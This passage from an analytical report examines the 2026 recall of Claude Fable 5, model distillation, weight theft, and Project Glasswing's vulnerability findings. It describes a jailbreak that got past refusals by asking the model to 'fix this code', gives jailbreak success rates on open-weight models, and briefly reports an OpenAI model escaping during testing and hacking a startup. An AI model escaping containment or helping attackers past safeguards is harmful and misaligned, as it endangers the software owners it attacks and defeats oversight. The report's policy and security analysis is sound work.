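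Researchers quickly questioned the timing. In SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, argues that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. He was counting from 1 July, when Fable 5 returned to general sale after its withdrawal in June. Counting from the original launch gives Moonshot 37 days, although Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. Lambert also thought that, given the timeline, Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher model.

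Even 37 days is very little time to train a model of K3's size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a new training run. Moonshot almost certainly began K3's main training before Fable 5 was on sale. It might still have fine-tuned K3 on some of Fable's answers late in the process. If so, Kratsios's accusation would be true, and the researchers would also be right that Fable explained little of K3's ability.

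The September advisory added detail to the accusation but did not resolve this. The agencies listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had used to train Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic's own report that month attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, a period that began before Fable 5 launched and ended after K3 did. Anthropic also reported that, over ten days, Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, the vast majority to Opus models. The attempt on Fable that Anthropic described in detail was by Z.ai.

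The public evidence that Moonshot learned from Claude is fairly strong, but the evidence that it learned much from Fable is weak. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the July claims, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. K3 did poorly at turning software flaws into working attacks, which suggests that Moonshot did not obtain the best American models' hacking skill, whatever it copied.

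The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected them in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. These denials add little evidence, because the US Treasury Secretary was threatening sanctions and both governments had a stake. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whose company might have been expected to support the claims, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

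Dated records could settle whether Moonshot used Fable's answers. Anthropic could show an independent evaluator how many answers Fable gave each day to accounts traced to Moonshot. Moonshot could show the evaluator when it collected its training data and when it finished each stage of training. The evaluator could compare the two sets of records without publishing either company's secrets.

Researchers could also look for traces of Fable 5 in K3 itself. A model that calls itself Claude has learned from Claude's text, but that text is all over the internet and could come from any version. Better evidence would be unusual mistakes or phrases that Fable 5 produces and earlier Claude models don't. If K3 shared many of them, that would suggest Moonshot trained it on Fable 5's outputs.

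Neither check would measure how much the copying helped. To measure that, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Only Moonshot could do this with K3's actual data. A host could run a similar experiment on an older open-weight model, using as many of its own model's answers as Moonshot allegedly took. Anyone estimating the lag needs to know the difference between the two copies, converted into months of ordinary progress.

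### Finding the same method independently

Competitors also learn from a hosted model without using it. Its release proves that a result is possible, so they know where to focus. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed after the first had done it.

Its two examples are AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models. AlphaFold 2 is the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers released their own reasoning models within months, some using much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

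AlphaFold 2 is a clearer case of rediscovery than o1, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning to train R1. If DeepSeek did, R1 combines rediscovery with distillation. Other developers built reasoning models around the same time, so copying probably wasn't essential, but their work doesn't show how much any copying helped DeepSeek.

Hosting the weights does not stop rivals from working out for themselves how to build a similar model. A developer could slow them by keeping its model's existence secret, but then it could not sell the model or warn defenders. Hiding research methods also helps, which may be one reason for Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings, but methods still spread as researchers change jobs and talk to one another.

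Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A company that understood a new method the day it was released would still need to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their methods and weights. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could just adopt other people's discoveries.

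### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the entire model without training anything. RAND, an American research organisation, produced the usual scale for judging how well a developer guards against this. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing employees to exploiting flaws in its software. Their scale has five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker it should usually stop.

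| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough effort behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
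| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

They thought a developer would need years of work, and probably help from national security agencies, to reach level 5. The scale dates from 2024, before AI models became good at finding software flaws. These models may have made some attacks much cheaper than the table suggests, though defenders can use them too.

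The best-known leak of model weights, that of Meta's first LLaMA model, required hardly any hacking. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted a copy for anyone to download, and Meta could not get it back. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a version of one of its older models. Neither developer was practising hosted custody in the full sense, since each had given the weights to others. But hosts also depend on the security of every organisation that holds a copy, including cloud partners.

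Insiders are a danger even at companies with excellent security. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The files were about Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not model weights. But according to prosecutors, he copied the files for about a year, and Google discovered it only months after he stopped.

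More recent evidence on the protection of weights is thin, partly because a developer that described its defences in detail would help attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security with more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The standard was meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers. It expressly excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders and by states that specifically target the company, which puts it below RAND's level 4.

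In April 2026 Anthropic also investigated claims that unauthorised people had got into Mythos Preview, according to ASIS International. If the claims were true, these people could use the model, which is much less serious than having a copy of its weights, because Anthropic could cut them off. Still, only about 40 organisations were supposed to have access.

The limits on outgoing data help because model files are enormous. A model of Kimi K3's size would take up about 1.4 terabytes if each parameter needed half a byte. A thief could copy it in about 31 hours at 100 megabits a second, but would need about 130 days at one megabit a second, giving the host a much better chance of noticing. The answers a model sends to users are only text and need far less capacity per customer, although a popular service sends a great deal of text in total. The limits won't stop someone who leaves the building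 with a storage drive. Nor does size alone protect a model, since criminals have taken more than a terabyte from a technology provider before.

### What each route does to a recall

Distillation shortens the lag before a rival has an equivalent model but can't remove it, because the rival has to wait for the host to release the model, then collect its answers, train on them and test the result. Suppose, for illustration, that an equivalent would take seven months to appear without distillation and five with it. A host that takes one month to notice a fault and act then has a recall window of four months instead of six. A host that takes five months has no window, when it would otherwise have had two months. Distillation therefore removes a larger share of the window when a harm takes longer to notice.

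The copy also usually lacks the original model's safeguards, and it may be worse at the ability that made the original dangerous. A host can further reduce the damage by limiting who may use its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because rivals can copy only the answers they can get.

Theft involves no such delay, because a thief could take a model's weights before its developer released it, or take a stronger model that the developer never meant to sell. Restricting customer access would help only by reducing the number of data centres that hold a copy. The safety classifiers that screen a hosted model's answers are separate systems, so the thief wouldn't get them with the weights. The model itself may still refuse some requests, but the thief can train it to stop.

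Even a small monthly risk of undetected theft adds up. If it were 2% (again an invented figure), the cumulative chance would be about 10% over five months and 22% over a year. The one-year figure is more relevant if a developer keeps a finished model for months before releasing it.

Who steals the model determines whether custody ends for everyone. Someone who posts the weights online eliminates the lag for the whole world, but the host at least finds out. A spy agency would more likely keep its copy secret. Recalling the model would then still work against ordinary criminals, who don't have the stolen copy, but not against the agency. The host might withdraw the model and tell hospitals and power companies that the danger had passed, without knowing that a hostile state was still running it.

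## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

When the US government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, no theft of the model's weights was publicly known, so Anthropic and its cloud partners presumably held every copy. Anthropic could therefore withdraw the model worldwide, and did so within hours.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and officials had not objected. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Someone at Anthropic told Axios that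 the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and provided no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence, wherever they lived. US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. That evening Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

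Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back before Fable 5. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore it to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, but anyone could sign up for it, whereas the government could name everyone who would get Mythos 5.

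Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement and set no criteria for doing so.

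### A disputed danger

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the June letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this odd because the regulation he cited concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, but the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, and he did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

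Officials gave more detail outside the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. He also said that Dario Amodei then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials told reporters that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the stronger model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

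Anthropic answered that it had seen only a narrow technique that turned up a few minor flaws, all of them already known, that other public models could also find. The government had given it nothing in writing about the technique. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object to the power itself. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei had written earlier that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable.

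A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything. But according to both sides, Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale after officials asked it to stop. This is some evidence for Hugging Face's 2024 prediction that hosts would hesitate to withdraw a popular product, although Anthropic may have kept selling the model only because it thought the finding was trivial.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, gave the best public description of the technique, which Kahn (2026) summarises in *'Fix this code'*. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to review software with known flaws for security issues, and it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs, and the researchers turned these by hand into scripts that could test them. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker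 could use the same request to locate weaknesses. Moussouris considered finding and repairing flaws the most valuable thing AI does for defenders, and thought any attempt to block it would only make the model less useful for defence.

Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding somewhat more serious than it first sounded.

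The government's evidence is harder to assess. On 18 June, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether open-weight models had the same ability. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, testified that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order did not go through interagency review, and that Kessler said it did not need to.

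### How much ability the recall removed

Anthropic ran the disputed tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Kimi K2.7's weights are public, so for this ability an uncontrolled equivalent already existed when the order arrived, and there was no recall window.

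Anthropic chose the tests and had an interest in this result, because it wanted its product back and was preparing to sell shares. An open letter signed by about 100 security professionals, including people at Google and Nvidia, offers some support. They wrote that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi K2.7 could all review code for flaws in a similar way. The letter is expert opinion about similar work rather than a repeat of Amazon's tests, but anyone who has Amazon's prompts can check by downloading Kimi K2.7 and running them.

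The recall also removed abilities that Amazon's technique may never have reached. No open-weight model in June could match Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, and the government acted 77 days before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. If a jailbreak had exposed that skill, the recall could have kept it from criminals for about that long, or somewhat less if they could get part of it from another host.

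Whether the recall was justified depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. Officials said it gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, while Anthropic and Moussouris described routine bug-fixing. The public evidence, which includes the prompts and a description of the output, favours Anthropic and Moussouris's account. The evidence for the officials' account has not been made public.

Anthropic says the Commerce Department's CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view fairly, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. However, Anthropic announced CAISI's view at the end of a negotiation that both sides wanted to settle.

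Strong safeguards can still fail. According to Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS, AISI took hours to get past the safeguards in single exchanges and days in longer tasks where the model works as an agent.

### Scoring a jailbreak

There was no agreed way to rate the severity of Amazon's finding. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. They may then raise the level but not lower it. The last column shows how this reference applies the criteria to Amazon's technique, based on its own reading of the public accounts.

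| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | None, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Several flaws at least |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack | A simple prompt, then some manual work |
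| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Very easily, once the press had printed it |

The technique might have scored fairly high on the last three, but under the draft a capability gain of zero ends the scoring and puts the finding at level 0. This rule makes marginal risk part of the decision to act.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. One that leads a model to it today rates zero because every scanner detects it. Severity can fall as other tools improve, even if the model doesn't change, so a withdrawal that was justified under the scale in June might be pointless by September.

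The draft's baseline includes other hosted models, so like other marginal-risk comparisons, it can overlook the value of a recall. If one trick unlocked two companies' models, each company could cite the other's model and report no capability gain. Reviewers could use their discretion to raise the level in such a case, but the baseline would be better limited to tools that nobody can withdraw. The problem didn't arise with Amazon's technique because nobody can recall Kimi K2.7.

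It also matters who scores the jailbreaks. Anthropic drafted the scale just after arguing that its own model's jailbreak added nothing, and the scale supports that conclusion. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" at once, but these need not include withdrawing the model. CNAS proposes similar criteria but would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. As the risk increased, the response would go from repairing the flaw, to broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. Under this plan, someone other than Anthropic would have run the Kimi K2.7 test, ideally before anyone lost access.

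### Who used the power, and who paid

In June 2026 the government decided to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and the developer objected. Advocates of custody usually assume that the developer will make this decision, but anyone who can compel the host can also force a recall. That power could be a useful check on a company with a financial reason to keep selling.

This government was a poor example of a neutral check, though. It had already blacklisted Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein adds that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills. But an official told Axios that no other model reached the level Mythos had set.

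The legal basis for the recall was also shaky. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, which are the technology itself, but users of a hosted model never receive them. Harvard Law Review notes that the export-control bureau has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Anthropic had long since complied by then. This suggests that a government can get a host to recall a model before arguing about whether it had the authority to order the recall.

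Customers lost less than they might have. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the error message that ended Willison's test recommended Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so although Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, few can have come to depend on it. The episode is good evidence that a host can switch off a widely available model within hours. It is much weaker evidence about withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies have relied on for a year, which O'Brien and colleagues expected to be dangerous.

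Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every internal tool that called either model, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically. Before switching to another model, they had to check their own policies and their promises to customers. Many contracts didn't help. Spencer Fane explains that suppliers typically owe credits for a short outage and that customers may be able to leave after a long one, but that the 18-day suspension fell between the two.

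Abroad, the order mainly damaged trust. Some Europeans had long worried that Washington could switch off American AI services. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time Washington had effectively done so. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

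Suppliers of open weights saw an opportunity. On 13 June Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, announced GLM-5.2 and expressed regret that access to leading models could end abruptly "for non-technical reasons". He timed the launch for 5:21, the minute Anthropic had received its order. But The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* observed that nobody could download the weights yet. Until Z.ai released them on 16 June, customers could use GLM-5.2 only through Z.ai's subscription, which Z.ai could cut off just as Anthropic had cut off access to its model.

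The recall probably helped Cohere, Moonshot and Z.ai market their models more than it sped up their releases. *Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists open-weight coding models from all three among the replacements that businesses considered that week, but two of the releases were already under way when the order came. Customers also did not leave American models in large numbers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found European businesses resisting the idea of buying local because they considered isolation inefficient.

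### When developers withdraw a model themselves

Developers have withdrawn models without being ordered to, but they lost little by giving up Tay, Galactica and the flattering GPT-4o update, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it. No developer in these cases had to take its best new product away from paying customers without an equally good replacement.

Google's removal of its open-weight Gemma models from AI Studio, a website for developers, shows how little a company can do once it has released a model's weights. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in a letter that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that Google announced the removal within hours of the letter's publication. Google acted about as fast as Anthropic did under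 a legal order.

The difference was that Google could not disable copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded. VentureBeat reported that the model stayed available through Google's API, so Google could have restricted access further, but the downloaded copies would still have worked. Three weeks later, in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained". Her office said more than 200 million people had downloaded it, though that figure probably counts downloads rather than people.

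Blackburn was arguing her own case, but she was right about the copies. A working recall would also have helped with Gemma's fault, as with GPT-4o's flattery, no matter how many other models were available. Blackburn reported that Google's hosted Gemini model did not invent accusations when asked the same question. If it had, Google could have corrected it for every user at once.

### Will the next recall be harder?

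Large losses from one recall may discourage the next, depending on who bears them. In an invented example, withdrawing a model causes a loss of 10 and prevents harm of 100 if the alarm is true. The public should want the model withdrawn whenever the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being true. A host that bears the whole loss but would suffer only a fifth of the harm will wait until the chance passes 50%. A government that bears none of the loss might act on almost any alarm.

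The recall of Fable 5 probably worsened hosts' incentives. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that orders like this have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might now hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. A company with that fear has good reason to be careful before release, when stopping costs it little, and to resist stopping afterwards. Since June, developers have taken some precautions earlier. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, after a government request.

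Customers can reduce the cost of a recall. Spencer Fane recommends contracts that specify what happens when a government removes a model, and suppliers who can show they have a substitute ready. If such preparation halved the cost in the example, the host would act at 25% instead of 50%. But some customers will prepare by moving to open weights, and the next recall won't affect them. Raconteur's report suggests that this group is still small in Europe, though a second or third cut-off could enlarge it.

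The government shows no sign of having been deterred. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process for sharing new models before release. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model escaped during testing and hacked a startup. One of them, Ted Lieu, had signed the June letter demanding the evidence against Fable 5. He evidently wanted the government to have this power, but with clearer rules.

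Developers may well recall models voluntarily less often, at least when the models are profitable and the dangers uncertain, while governments become more willing to demand recalls. One episode can't establish either trend, but hosts did learn from it that refusing an informal request can lead to an order that shuts out their own foreign staff. Next time, a host may agree to such a request over the phone, which would leave outsiders with even less evidence than they had in June for judging whether the danger was real.

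## Custody against misuse and what defenders did with the time

Recalling a model limits misuse only until there is an equally capable model that no one can recall, because criminals who want help breaking into computers will use any model that provides it. The time before that happens matters more for deliberate misuse than for faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which hardly anyone would seek out in another model.

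Some attackers will switch to an open-weight model before it matches hosted models in capability, because a weaker model that helps is more useful to them than a stronger one that refuses. The nonprofit SaferAI gave several models offensive hacking tasks, and biology tasks with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic published that study and has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests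 on that model.

A recall is most useful when a host's safeguards fail, which they often do. It adds little when they hold, because attackers never got the dangerous help. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that work on many kinds of request) in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Bans and disrupted campaigns

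Until an equivalent arrives, a host fights misuse largely by finding the accounts responsible and banning them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise the work rather than by technical skill, and it updated its classifiers to look for them.

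Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't indicate how much misuse it fails to catch.

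Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. The restrictions on the stronger models may have worked, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected. The cases show that people can do serious harm with models below the frontier. By July, GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, so withdrawing Opus 4.6 then would have done little to stop an attacker who could run GLM-5.2.

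Some criminals were at least considering the switch. Nine days after GLM-5.2's weights came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could use private AI agents throughout an attack, from breaking in to spreading across the victim's network.

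But forum talk is much weaker evidence than attacks. Lambert observed, in an article summarised by Blog Donweb (2026), that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who run their own copy leave no records with a host, and a victim may be unable to tell which model the attacker used.

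Bans keep some of their value after an equivalent model becomes available elsewhere, because a host can still catch people who can't switch or don't bother to.

### How Project Glasswing used the time

Banning attackers leaves the flaws in the software they attack. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the best test of whether defenders can use the preparation time. It gave trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners searched their own software, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

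The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In total, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

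Early access to Mythos Preview doesn't explain all of this. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives equal credit to Mozilla's improved techniques for steering models and filtering out their mistakes. Anthropic also reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Those flaws may have been easier to find or less serious, but defenders could evidently do a lot of useful work without an exclusive model.

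Outsiders can follow the open-source half of Glasswing much better because companies often fix their own software quietly. When a Claude model flags a possible flaw, Anthropic usually passes it to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem and rates its severity. If the flaw is real and has no fix yet, the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, get a detailed report. By convention they have 90 days to repair the flaw before the finder publishes the details.

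By 22 May Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4%). One flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Anthropic had by then reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

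### Schneier's criticism and the November count

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He accepted that it was finding flaws, some dangerous, but objected that "almost none of them has been patched". He thought the data looked suspicious and said Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

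Anthropic had already explained that finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check them, report them, and write and distribute the repairs. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time. It added that most reports were still inside the 90-day period and that it was probably missing some unannounced repairs. It wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

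More recent figures allow a test of these explanations. The table shows two counts, both covering flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May count to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the count for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
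| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Schneier's complaint about patching has held up fairly well. The 90-day period for everything reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if every patch released up to November had gone to those early reports, roughly three in five of them would still be unpatched. Between 22 May and November, maintainers released about three patches a day, while Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if nobody reported another.

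The true backlog is probably less alarming. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Some real flaws are in code that attackers normally can't reach, so maintainers may reasonably leave them unfixed. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix is released, even if no one has installed it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 217 fixes, and calls the record "a staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck also took a surge in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines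 a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has an interest in the dispute, as Anthropic does.

VulnCheck's account of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is more damaging to Anthropic. Of the 34 reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner that curl has published, curl's maintainers rejected 19, rated six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. Cornelißen adds that after hours of checking, only one minor flaw remained from an earlier batch of five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. Every false alarm takes up human time, which Anthropic itself identifies as the bottleneck. Since late October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it was getting too many.

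Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to satisfy, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses it by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can use it to check that the finding hasn't been rewritten. Until then, outsiders have to wait to learn whether the finding was important.

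The number of attacks Glasswing prevented is harder to estimate. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic, and it took this as a sign that the flaws weren't very dangerous. But exploitation would also be rare if defenders had repaired the flaws in time. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the Glasswing flaws with similar ones that nobody reported early.

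### Five months minus ninety days

GLM-5.3's weights became public 143 days after Glasswing began. Fasano and colleagues treat that as the end of the head start, writing that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In one comparison reported by Blog Donweb, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

Maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix a reported flaw. They had that long before an equivalent model was available only if Anthropic reported the flaw in the first 53 of the 143 days, by 30 May. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, under a third of its November total. If patches arrived steadily between May and November, maintainers had patched about 415 of the reported flaws when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

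Paying more people to check reports and write fixes would have made those months more useful. Anthropic did fund the checking of reports and joined an Open Source Security Foundation project that supports maintainers, but reports still grew much faster than patches. A host could lengthen its model's exclusive period and gain little if the extra months only add to a queue that maintainers can't work through.

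### When a fix helps attackers

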